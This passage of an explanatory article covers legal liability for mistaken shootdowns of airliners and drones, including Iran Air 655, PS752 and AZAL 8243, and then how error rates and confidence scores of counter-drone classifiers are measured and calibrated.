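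The court wrote that the government would have been just as immune if the crew had shot down a civilian plane deliberately rather than by mistake. It gave three reasons for the exception: Congress did not want troops to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits; it would make little sense to compensate victims of negligence when war deliberately harms so many others; and few Americans would want to punish service members for trying to save their own lives. The second reason fits Flight 655 poorly. Its passengers included Italians, Yugoslavs, Emiratis, Indians and Pakistanis, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements With Foreign Countries*, and none of their countries was at war with the United States.

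In May 1989, Iran sued the United States over the shootdown at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The two governments settled, and the court removed the case from its list without ruling on it (International Court of Justice, 1996). Under the settlement (International Court of Justice, *Settlement Agreement*), the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The $131.8 million also settled unrelated cases before another tribunal, so it overstates the compensation for the shootdown. The agreement recorded the United States' "deep regret" and barred the use of the settlement as a legal precedent.

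The Justice Department had advised that the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury fund for claims against the government, could pay for such a settlement. The fund is separate from the Navy's budget.

### Ukraine International 752

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Most of the passengers were travelling to Canada, according to iNFOnews' *Court upholds ruling requiring airline to compensate families of Flight PS752 victims*, so much of the litigation took place there.

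Iran's aviation authority blamed human error. It said the missile unit had not realigned its radar properly after moving, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the wrong direction, and the operator fired without permission. In 2021 a Canadian government team found no evidence of premeditation but blamed Iran's recklessness and incompetence. A month earlier, in a case that Iran did not defend, an Ontario judge had found that the missile launches were probably intentional and amounted to terrorism. Canadian law normally gives foreign states immunity from lawsuits but withholds it from listed supporters of terrorism, so Iran would probably have kept its immunity if the judge had accepted that the launch was an honest mistake. The court later awarded C$107 million to relatives of six victims, who then had to find Iranian assets to seize.

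Families also sued the airline, although it had neither misidentified the aircraft nor fired the missile. The claim rests on the Montreal Convention of 1999, under which an airline owes proven damages for a passenger's death up to a cap, whether or not it was at fault. Nelligan Law, a Canadian firm, puts the cap at about C$230,000 at the time of the crash. The Law Times article *Litigation among few such cases tried under Montreal Convention, says lawyer* explains that above the cap, the airline must still pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that a third party was solely to blame. An error by the missile crew therefore does not clear the airline if the airline also made one.

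After an 18-day trial, described in Mondaq's *Airline held liable in landmark case involving conflict zone*, Justice Jasmine Akbarali found in June 2024 that Ukraine International had been negligent in letting the flight leave Tehran without properly assessing the risk that morning. The airline argued on appeal that other airlines had made the same decision, that the relevant governments had permitted the flight and that nobody could have foreseen a shootdown, according to Polyzogopoulos (2025) in *Court of Appeal Summaries*. Three judges of the Court of Appeal for Ontario unanimously dismissed the appeal in *N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC* (2025), leaving the airline's liability uncapped.

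An airline can owe full compensation for failing to foresee that someone else might misidentify its aircraft. Iran International's *Ontario upholds order for Ukrainian airline to pay PS752 damages* (2025) reported that the families said the ruling did not lessen Iran's responsibility. Still, the families may find it easier to collect from the airline than from Iran.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom sued Iran at the ICJ in July 2023 under a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aviation. In January 2024 they brought a separate complaint to ICAO's governing council under Article 3 bis. Iran argued that the council had no power to hear the complaint. The council rejected that argument in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the ICJ the following month. By then, neither body had ruled on whether Iran was liable.

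### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Russia took almost ten months to admit that its air defences had damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny on 25 December 2024. The plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russian officials at first suggested a collision with birds, according to Fakti.bg's *Moscow admitted to the shooting down of the Azerbaijani plane*. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged Russia's role but said that debris from a missile exploding nearby, not a direct hit, had damaged the plane. He named Ukrainian drones in the area and technical faults in the air-defence system as the two main causes, according to OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

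Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement on 15 April 2026. Report's *Russia to pay compensation over AZAL plane crash* (2026) translates their joint statement as attributing the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air-defence system in Russian airspace, while OC Media translated the phrase as an "unintentional strike". The Russian wording in Report's *Россия выплатит компенсации в связи с крушением самолета AZAL* (2026) is closer to "unintended triggering", which suggests that the weapon fired by accident and would point to bad equipment or maintenance. Putin's mention of drones suggests instead that someone, or some software, mistook the airliner for one. The statement doesn't settle which explanation is right, and Kazakhstan's investigation was still open when the governments issued it.

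The two governments agreed on compensation without saying how much Russia would pay, to whom or when. Russia had earlier pointed to almost $4.5 million in insurance payments covering 46 of the 62 passengers. Azerbaijan called that misleading because the money came through the airline's insurance and did not settle any debt the Russian state owed. In July 2026 Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov declared all issues from the crash settled, but the Russian state media article reporting this gave no sum (Mironov, 2026, *РФ и Азербайджан урегулировали все вопросы, связанные с авиакатастрофой AZAL*). Putin had promised to hold those involved responsible, but in April OC Media found no sign that anyone had faced consequences.

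### When an honest mistake is an excuse

Whether an honest mistake protects a state from a lawsuit depends on where the victims sue. In the American case *Koohi*, it didn't matter whether the mistake was honest, because immunity covered the whole act. In the Ontario case against Iran, a finding of honest error would probably have preserved Iran's immunity. Neither immunity rule determines whether the state broke international law.

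There is disagreement over whether self-defence requires a real attack or only a reasonable belief in one. A state relying on reasonable belief can argue that waiting for certainty may be fatal. An Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in the Gulf only 14 months before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The opposing argument is that the flight's passengers had attacked nobody, so the Vincennes was not actually defending itself against them. The ICJ's 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment supports this stricter view because it required the United States to prove that Iran had in fact attacked it, although the case concerned deliberate strikes on oil installations and not a misidentified aircraft.

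Manufacturers have strong protection from liability for the use of their equipment in combat. The *Koohi* court held that neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people targeted by the armed forces. Outside combat, a supplier can use a defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case over a military helicopter. The supplier must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them and that the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. A company that hid its classifier's false-alarm rate would have trouble meeting the last condition.

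Individual operators are usually not punished for a reasonable mistake, since serious crimes generally require intent or recklessness. But Iran imprisoned the commander of the unit that shot down Flight 752 and gave nine others shorter sentences. An airline has a harder time defending itself under the Montreal Convention, because it must prove that it was not negligent.

### US law on bringing down a drone

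A drone is an aircraft under US federal law, as the National Transportation Safety Board confirmed in 2014 in a case about a small camera drone. Wilfully damaging or destroying an aircraft is generally a federal crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Jamming a drone's radio link or taking over its controls may also break laws on radio interference, hacking and wiretapping. Homeowners who shoot down a drone over their garden are not exempt from these laws.

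Congress has made exceptions for certain agencies. Under 10 U.S.C. 130i, the Pentagon may act against a drone that threatens certain military facilities or assets in the United States, and 6 U.S.C. 124n gives similar powers to the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. Both statutes allow officials to track a drone, warn its pilot, take control of it, seize it or use reasonable force to destroy it. In December 2025 Congress extended such powers to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence act. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

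The statutes excuse some mistakes because people have to judge threats before knowing the outcome. Section 124n requires a "credible threat", a term the departments define in consultation with the Department of Transportation. Justice Department guidance from 2020 refers to a reasonable likelihood of harm if nobody stops the drone. An officer who fires at a lawful drone could therefore stay within the law, but only if the officer had good reason to think it was a threat.

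This test is hard to apply to Fort Hancock. The agencies' joint statement, as Slayton reported it, referred to "counter-unmanned aircraft system authorities" without naming a statute. It also didn't identify the facility at risk, so the public can't check whether the legal conditions for firing existed.

### What the owner of a lawful drone can claim

The owner of a drone that officials destroy by mistake has several possible claims, none of them easy.

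| Claim | What the owner must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act | A federal employee was negligent under state law | Immunity for policy judgements |
| Military Claims Act | Military personnel or noncombat activities caused the damage | The military decides, usually without court review |
| Civil rights suit against local police | Officers seized or destroyed the drone unreasonably | Immunity unless they broke clearly established law |
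| Fifth Amendment | The government took property for public use | Courts often exempt necessary police action |

Before suing under the Federal Tort Claims Act, the owner must file a claim with the agency, and has two years to do so. The combat exception from *Koohi* should not defeat a claim from the Texas border, because the court tied it to hostilities with another nation's military, which a drug cartel is not. The discretionary-function exception is a bigger obstacle because it protects officials' policy judgements, even careless ones. It does not protect an employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule. If written procedures required soldiers to call the border agency before firing and nobody called, an owner's case would be much stronger. Agencies that want to avoid claims therefore have a reason to keep their procedures vague.

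In *Martin v. United States* (2025), FBI agents had raided the wrong house in Atlanta, and the family living there sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Supreme Court revived the case but sent it back to the appeals court to decide whether the discretionary-function exception applied. Destroying the wrong drone raises much the same unsettled question.

The constitutional claim is weaker in Texas. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the regional federal appeals court refused compensation to a woman whose house police had wrecked while pursuing a fugitive, because the damage was necessary in an emergency. The owner of a harmless drone could argue that destroying it was never necessary, but a court might consider only how the situation looked to the officers at the time.

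Many owners would not find it worth suing. The Tort Claims Act limits a lawyer's fee to 25% of the award once a case reaches court, which is at most $750 for a hypothetical $3,000 drone. If the owner wins, the Judgment Fund pays most awards above $2,500, so the agency that made the mistake may bear little of the cost. At Fort Hancock the owner was another federal agency, and no private claimant had a reason to test any of these laws.

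### How Germany treats an apparent threat

Under German police law, courts judge whether officers could intervene by what a reasonable officer would have believed at the time, but they judge compensation with hindsight. If the danger turns out to have been only apparent, and the owner did nothing to create that appearance, the owner can recover the loss even though the police acted lawfully. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this principle in 1992.

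Under the rule, a surveyor who had permission and broadcast identification but still lost a drone to a false alarm would have a strong claim. An owner who had switched off the identification signal would have a weaker one, as would an owner in the position of the American border agency, which had not told the Pentagon about its flight. Compensation under the rule need not make officers hesitate, because paying the owner does not mean that anyone did wrong.

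In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked airliner, holding that the state could not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The court's objection did not extend to an aircraft with nobody on board. A system that mistakes a distant light aeroplane for a small drone would therefore endanger the crew and put the aircraft in the wrong legal category.

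### Wrongly accused people and stranded passengers

Sussex Police arrested a couple at their home in Crawley on 21 December 2018, while Gatwick was still recovering from a closure caused by drone sightings. The man flew model aircraft as a hobby. His employer said he had been at work during the sightings, but the police held the couple for about 36 hours before releasing them without charge. Newspapers published the couple's names and photographs.

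In England, an arrest without a warrant requires reasonable grounds for suspicion and a need to make the arrest. An honest belief that someone is guilty is not enough. The couple sued for wrongful arrest and false imprisonment, and the force settled in 2020 for a sum that included their legal costs. Because the case never reached trial, no court ruled on whether owning drones or model aircraft could justify suspicion. Newspapers now take a greater legal risk if they identify a suspect before charge, because the UK Supreme Court held in *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022) that a person under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until charged.

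Passengers delayed by a closure mostly deal with their airline. Under EU law, the airline owes no cash compensation if it proves that "extraordinary circumstances" caused the disruption and that it could not reasonably have avoided it. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Moens v Ryanair* (2019) that a runway closure after a fuel spill could qualify. A closure over a party balloon mistaken for a drone probably would too, because the airline has no more control over a false alarm than over a real drone. In *McDonagh v Ryanair* (2013), a case about the Icelandic ash cloud, the court refused to cap what airlines must spend on meals and hotels. In the United States, passengers who turn down an alternative to a cancelled flight can get a refund but have no general right to compensation for their time.

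Cooper lists third-party claims among the risks of even a short airport shutdown. But a passenger who sued the police or the airport would struggle to win. English and American courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss to someone who has suffered no injury or property damage and has no contract with the defendant. Making airports pay for every cautious closure would also conflict with their duty to suspend flights in unsafe conditions.

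### Records and human judgement

Investigators could prove that the airliner shot down by the USS Vincennes had been climbing, but only because the ship had recorded its data. Several witnesses remembered the airliner descending. A drone owner who claims that a classifier mislabelled the aircraft needs similar records, and the agency that fired will usually hold them.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to log events automatically so that people can trace faults and monitor performance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The main duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the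 National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many counter-drone systems may never fall under these articles. The AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company runs it. A police force or airport cannot rely on that exclusion for ordinary law enforcement or safety work, but the articles apply only if its classifier counts as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses mostly covers judgements about people and does not mention sorting drones from birds. Civil aviation products also have their own safety law, and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly. An airport that wants logs good enough to settle a dispute should therefore require them in its purchase contract.

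American counter-drone statutes generally let agencies keep communications intercepted from a drone for no more than 180 days, unless they need them longer for an investigation or litigation. The limit protects pilots' privacy, but it also means that evidence could be lost before a pilot learns who destroyed the drone. A pilot who learns this late should promptly ask the agency in writing to preserve everything.

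The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its January 2023 text does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own normally needs senior officials' approval before development and again before use. The directive exempts some supervised systems that defend staffed bases against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles or drones, so an automatic counter-drone weapon might avoid that review. The directive cannot ensure that a supervisor would catch a wrong label in time.

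The directive also calls for testing to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. The soldiers at Fort Hancock apparently meant to hit the drone but were wrong about whose it was, so it is unclear whether their mistake would count as an unintended engagement.

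## Measuring error rates and calibrating confidence scores

Suppose a system follows 10,000 tracks a day, one of which is a real threat. Its classifier catches 95% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tracks. The 9,999 harmless tracks produce about 100 false alarms a day, while the one threat produces an average of 0.95 correct alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are real threats, is therefore 0.95 divided by 100.94, or about 0.9%, even though the classifier's error rates seem low.

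Precision is this low because the base rate, the share of all tracks that are real threats, is so low. If a tester tried the same classifier on 50 threats and 50 harmless objects, it would raise on average 47.5 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones, a precision of 99%. In service, even catching every threat would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

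Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading when threats are rare. The classifier in the example is 99% accurate, but software that labelled every track harmless would be 99.99% accurate without catching a single threat.

### Rates per reading, per track and per day

Many classifiers score the same track repeatedly. Suppose one scores each second of camera footage separately, wrongly flags 0.1% of these one-second windows, and raises an alarm as soon as it flags any window. A harmless two-minute track contains 120 windows. The classifier would flag about 11% of such tracks if its errors were independent, but only 0.1% if they all came from a few unusual objects that it misclassifies in every window. With 10,000 such tracks a day, the same error rate per window would produce about 1,130 false alarms in the first case and 10 in the second.

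An airport can use its daily false alarm rate to estimate how many interruptions to expect, but that rate doesn't apply to other sites. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless tracks raises two false alarms a day at an airfield with 200 such tracks a day and 100 at one with 10,000. The count also depends on the tracking software. If the software splits one gull's flight into five tracks, the classifier can wrongly flag the same bird five times.

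The term "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. It usually means the share of non-threats that the system flags. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a method from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) for testing drone detectors, instead divides false alarms by all alarms, which gives 1 minus precision. The classifier in the opening example has a false-alarm rate of 1% by the usual definition and 99% by CEN's. In a test with no drones present, every alarm is false, so CEN's rate is 100% whether the system raises one alarm or 500.

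CEN also measures track spuriousness, which it describes as the average number of false tracks at any moment. That average would distinguish a nearly clean screen from a crowded one. But *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), an overview by the method's developers, divides by the total number of tracks, so one false track on an otherwise empty screen scores the same as twenty false tracks would. The overview also measures false positives by how long they last. A balloon that fools the system for 20 minutes counts as much as 40 birds that fool it for 30 seconds each, although the birds could cause 40 interruptions. A buyer comparing two suppliers therefore needs the raw counts of alarms, tracks and hours.

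An overall false-alarm rate can hide the errors that matter most to owners of lawful drones. Suppose 50 of the 9,999 harmless tracks are authorised drones, and the classifier flags 20 of them along with 80 of the other tracks. The overall rate is still 1%, but the rate for authorised drones is 40%. Birds and airliners are so numerous that the overall rate mostly reflects the classifier's good results on them.

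Telling authorised drones from unauthorised ones is a separate classification problem. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2017) treated it as one in *An Amateur Drone Surveillance System Based on Cognitive Internet of Things*, using the example of a major event where only authorised drones may fly. CEN suggests a harder test case, an authorised drone that broadcasts its identity but has left its agreed flight plan. A trial with only birds and hostile drones would not reveal the kind of mistake the military made at Fort Hancock, where it shot down another agency's drone.

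### How many clean trials a claim needs

A supplier who reports no false alarms in 100 trials hasn't shown that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, 100 trials would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

If each trial has a probability p of a false alarm, the probability of none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate when a test produces no false alarms. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. If any false alarms occur, the tester needs more trials.

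| False alarms seen | 95% upper bound on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

A site with 10,000 tracks a day collects 30,000 in three days. Staff can manage the checking because almost every track is harmless and they need to investigate only the alarms. But the tracks are not independent trials, since the same few hundred gulls may cross the radar repeatedly in the same weather. Three calm days in May are also a poor guide to a foggy week in November. A cautious tester would therefore treat each day as one trial. Thirty days without a false alarm would then show only that fewer than about 10% of days have one, provided that the test days resemble future days.

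The same limit applies separately to each kind of aircraft. If a system raises no false alarms in fifty authorised drone flights, its false alarm rate for authorised drones could still be 6%, however many thousands of birds it has correctly ignored.

Misses are more expensive to measure because someone has to fly test threats. Mobility Engineering's *Regulation and Technology Changes Needed for Drone Detection, Mitigation in US Airspace* described a two-week FAA trial with more than 100 home-built and commercial drones. According to an FAA video, the equipment detected and identified them all. If each drone counts as one trial, the miss rate could still be as high as 3%. The result also doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that flagged everything in the sky would also have caught every drone.

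### Official tests at airports

The FAA and other agencies assessed drone detectors at airports in Atlantic City, New York, Denver and Dallas-Fort Worth between February 2016 and December 2017. In a letter to airport operators, the FAA (2018) called the technology "not ready for use in domestic civil airport environments". Radio traffic around airports was heavier than expected and sometimes made detection impossible. The equipment had difficulty with hovering and autonomous drones. It also needed many staff, partly to recognise when it had mistaken another moving object for a drone.

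The letter gave no error rates. A Bloomberg article in Insurance Journal that December said the systems had produced "a large number of false sightings", a stronger claim than the letter made. The staffing finding shows that false alarms were common enough to create work, but not how common they were.

A later programme tested equipment for detecting and stopping drones at Atlantic City, Syracuse, Columbus, Huntsville and Seattle-Tacoma. Testing began in February 2022 and was due to run until September 2023, according to the FAA's *Airport Safety and Airspace Hazard Mitigation and Enforcement (Section 383)*. The testers flew 42 drones on 14,772 flights, as Lyons and Patterson (2024) reported in *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process*. They evaluated 21 detection technologies and nine for stopping drones.

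Lyons and Patterson gave a "success rate" of 62% for the detection technologies, meaning that 13 of the 21 completed the programme, not that they detected 62% of drones. The completion rate was higher among detection suppliers, at nine of 11. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* confirmed that the FAA was still analysing how well the equipment had performed.

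If a single detector had been tested on all 14,772 flights without a miss, its miss rate would probably be below 1 in 4,900. But the FAA spread the flights over five airports, so the bound for any one detector at any one airport would be much weaker. Every flight also put a real drone in the air, so to measure false alarms, the testers would need to have logged what the detectors reported when no test drone was flying.

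American airports were still waiting for a performance standard. In FAA's *UAS Detection Mitigation Systems ARC Final Report* (2024), an advisory committee proposed minimum standards and testing in varied environments. In slides from 2024, FAA scheduled minimum standards for detection equipment for 2025 and further research until 2028. In July 2026, FAA researchers and the Transportation Security Administration were still verifying counter-drone systems at a Florida test range, according to *Risk Appetite and RF Threshold Associated with C-UAS in an Airport Environment* (Chen, 2026).

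The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) has published a method for testing drone detection systems, but no results have been published. Geert De Cubber, a roboticist who helped lead the method's development, told Janes (2023) that companies' claims to detect 90% or 95% of drones were "worthless" without a standard test. CEN published the method as a workshop agreement, which it describes as "in no way" an official standard. Several organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its German counterpart, DIN, are working on other standards.

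Under CEN's method, every test drone carries a GPS logger, and testers compare the logged path with the tracks the system reports. They record the wind, rain, visibility and radio traffic, and CEN suggests hiring a falconer to supply birds. Some runs have no drone, so that testers can count false alarms. Testers can run all the passive sensors at the same time, but they must test radars one at a time because radars may interfere with one another. Two radars may therefore be tested in different weather and with different birds.

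The developers tested the method at Athens Airport, a Belgian military base and a Spanish test centre, with police flying some of the drones on unannounced routes. They withheld the performance data as security-sensitive. This is understandable, because a smuggler could use a list of blind spots, but it prevents lawful drone owners from checking how often these systems make mistakes. The definitions in the 2025 overview also treat a false positive mainly as a bird, vehicle or weather effect mistaken for a drone. Under those definitions, a detector could get a perfect score even if it wrongly classified an authorised drone as hostile.

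### What drone sightings can show

Public sighting reports are easier to obtain than test results. According to the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, pilots, members of the public and police send the agency more than 100 reports a month. The FAA counted 601 between April and June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter.

Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, put this rise in context with earlier figures of 617 reports in the second quarter of 2025, 532 in the third and 304 in the fourth. Reports increase in warm weather, and the second-quarter total for 2026 was about 3% lower than a year earlier. Khan (2026), whose company sells drone-detection technology, compared only the two latest quarters in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* and called the reports "601 warnings".

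A reported sighting also doesn't confirm that a drone was present. On 26 June 2026, a United Airlines crew reported a possible drone near Newark, but a review by the FAA, FBI and local police found no evidence of one. Three days later, a JetBlue pilot approaching New York's JFK airport reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet, and inspectors found no damage. The inspection is good evidence against a collision, but the Newark review is weaker evidence against a drone, because one that flies past without touching anything may leave no trace. According to Fortune (2017), the FAA said that every reported drone collision it had investigated turned out to be a bird, a wire, a post or a structural failure.

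Some drone sighting reports concern drones flying lawfully. The drone lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht told DRONELIFE (2020) that nobody had removed lawful flights from the data, although the FAA had approved thousands of flights near airports. The Academy of Model Aeronautics reviewed an early set of reports and found many of them harmless, though it represents hobby pilots and so had an interest in that conclusion. The data also included balloons, birds, kites and a "blob", according to Popular Science's *96 percent of pilot-reported drone sightings are totally benign*.

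The same confusion arose on a larger scale when people on the US East Coast reported thousands of drones in late 2024. Federal officials thought many of them had seen crewed aircraft, according to Flying's *Officials Believe Many Drone Sightings Are ‘Cases of Mistaken Identity’*, though security staff at military bases confirmed some real drones. According to Scientific American, most of the real drones people reported were in legal airspace. The FAA tested drone detectors in New Jersey the following year and denied any link with the sightings, but Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy implied there was one, according to TWZ's *FAA Testing Drone Detection Systems In New Jersey*.

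Sighting counts help an airport plan how many people it needs to answer reports, and at what time of year. They can't supply a false-alarm rate, because nobody counts the times an observer saw a bird and correctly ignored it. They don't give the base rate of threats either, because many reports are wrong and many drones go unseen. They also mostly measure human error, since only 5% of the more than 200 European incidents behind the 2025 overview showed signs of a working detection system. A classifier trained on such reports as examples of threats would learn the witnesses' mistakes.

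### Calibrating a confidence score

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often threats occur, so that about 80% of the tracks it scores at 0.8 are threats. To check this, an analyst groups tracks with known outcomes into score bands and compares each band's average score with its actual share of threats.

| Average score in band | Tracks | Real threats | Actual share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
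| 0.1 | 600 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

A reliability diagram plots the average score along the bottom and the actual share up the side. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. All three points here fall below it because the classifier overstates the threat in every band.

The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number. It averages the gaps, weighting each by its band's share of the tracks: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.11. The result depends on how the analyst chooses the bands, and errors in opposite directions within a band can cancel out.

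The Brier score can be calculated without grouping tracks into bands. It is the average squared difference between each track's score and its outcome, where a threat is 1 and a non-threat is 0. If every track in the example has its band's average score, the Brier score is 0.13. Replacing the three scores with each band's actual share of threats would lower it to about 0.11. It would not fall to zero, because the top band would still mix 140 threats with 60 harmless objects. Better calibration makes the scores reflect that mixture more accurately, but it doesn't separate the two groups.

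Both measures can look excellent when threats are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tracks score 0.9, only one of them is a threat, and the remaining scores are perfectly calibrated. The high scores exceed the actual threat rate among those tracks by 0.89, but the tracks are only 1% of the total, so the expected calibration error is below 0.01. A classifier that scores every track 0.0001 does even better on both measures, although it can't pick out the threat. An auditor should therefore check calibration separately among the tracks that score high enough to trigger a response.

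### Temperature scaling step by step

Neural networks often give scores that are too extreme. Temperature scaling corrects this by adjusting a single number, the temperature T, after training.

1. The developer finishes training the classifier and leaves it unchanged.
2. The developer sets aside tracks with known outcomes that the classifier did not see in training.
3. For each track, the software takes the raw output z, before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. With two labels, the usual conversion is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a raw output of 4 becomes 0.98.
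4. The software divides every raw output by T before converting it. With T = 2, the output of 4 becomes 2, and the score falls to 0.88.
5. It tries different values of T and keeps the one with the lowest average log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident mistakes.
6. The developer checks the result on a third set of tracks, then uses the same T in service.

A temperature of 2 is about right for tracks with a raw output of 4 if about 88% of them are threats. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) popularised temperature scaling after finding that modern image classifiers were often overconfident and that this one adjustment removed much of the calibration error.

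Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores when there are two labels, so if the classifier scores a gull as more threatening than a drone, the gull will still score higher after scaling. It can change which tracks raise an alarm, because a track that scored 0.98 may now fall below a fixed threshold of 0.90. It also can't correct a consistent bias toward one label. In the table above, only 30% of tracks that score 0.5 are threats, but temperature scaling leaves their score at 0.5 because their raw output is zero and stays zero whatever T is. A related method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant to the raw output and can shift such scores down.

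A temperature that suits one set of conditions may not suit another. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues compared calibration methods on image, text and advertising data and found that good calibration on familiar data did not guarantee good calibration on altered data. Drone detectors face many such changes. The 2025 overview reports that they work less well amid heavy radio traffic, in bad weather and when several objects are flying, but gives no figures for the decline. CEN warns that manufacturers' data sheets generally omit the weather conditions during testing.

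A developer who chose the temperature T using clear-day images should expect the confidence scores to be unreliable in fog. A separate temperature for fog would help, but only with enough labelled foggy tracks. Until those exist, it would be safer for the system to mark its fog scores as unchecked.

### Correcting for rarer threats

Developers often train and calibrate a classifier on data in which half the examples are threats, because it would learn little from one threat among thousands of birds. Its scores are then calibrated for a setting in which half of all tracks are threats. Correcting them for the actual proportion of threats is easiest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false.

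A score of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. In the training data the odds before looking at the track were even, so the evidence from the track multiplied them by nine. If one track in 1,000 is a threat in service, the starting odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying by nine gives 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The general formula is:

corrected odds = score odds × (starting odds in service ÷ starting odds in training)

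| Score learned on half-threat data | If 1 track in 100 is a threat | If 1 in 1,000 | If 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The base-rate correction assumes that the original scores were calibrated and that threats and harmless objects each look the same in service as they did in training. If the training set had no balloons and the site has many, adjusting the base rate will not fix the scores.

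It also requires someone to know the base rate. If an operator knows only that it lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.99 could mean anything from a 1% to a 50% chance that the track is a threat. Displaying that range would be more honest than picking one figure, especially if the response is to fire a laser. If the classifier already uses a track's closeness to the border to raise its score, an operator who also assumes a higher base rate near the border counts the same evidence twice.

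### When sensors repeat the same mistake

Agreement between sensors can be strong evidence. Suppose a radar, a camera and a radio receiver all indicate a threat, and each finding alone multiplies the odds by ten. If one track in 1,000 is a threat and the sensors' errors are independent, the odds rise from 1:999 to 1,000:999, a probability of about 50%. If the sensors all make the same errors, the odds rise only tenfold, to a probability of about 1%.

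Real sensors usually fall in between. Suppose that once the radar has raised an alarm, the camera's agreement multiplies the odds by only three, and the receiver's agreement then multiplies them by only two. The combined factor for all three sensors is 60, and the probability is just under 6%. Treating the sensors as independent would overstate that probability almost ninefold.

Sensors can share an error in several ways. When a radar points a camera, both may follow the wrong object. Fog degrades both visible-light and thermal cameras. Two classifiers trained on the same pictures may both mistake a balloon for a drone. People can repeat an error too. On the USS Vincennes, the captain heard false reports of a descent from two people, but both reports came from the same source.

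Ding and colleagues note that designers often combine sensors with a "product model", which multiplies their evidence as if the sensors were independent, and that this model gives worse results when the sensors are not independent. They suggest using copulas, which are functions that describe how several measurements vary together. Fitting a copula takes many examples recorded by the sensors together, and cases where several sensors misjudge the same harmless object may be too rare to measure well.

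A simpler check is to count how often two sensors flag the same harmless track. Suppose each wrongly flags 1% of harmless tracks and catches 95% of threats. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 0.01% of harmless tracks, and the second alarm would multiply the odds of a threat by 95. If both actually flag 0.5%, the second sensor flags half of the harmless tracks that the first one flags, and its alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.9, assuming the sensors still miss threats independently.

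### Conformal prediction and the "unknown" label

A classifier can also give a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 95%.

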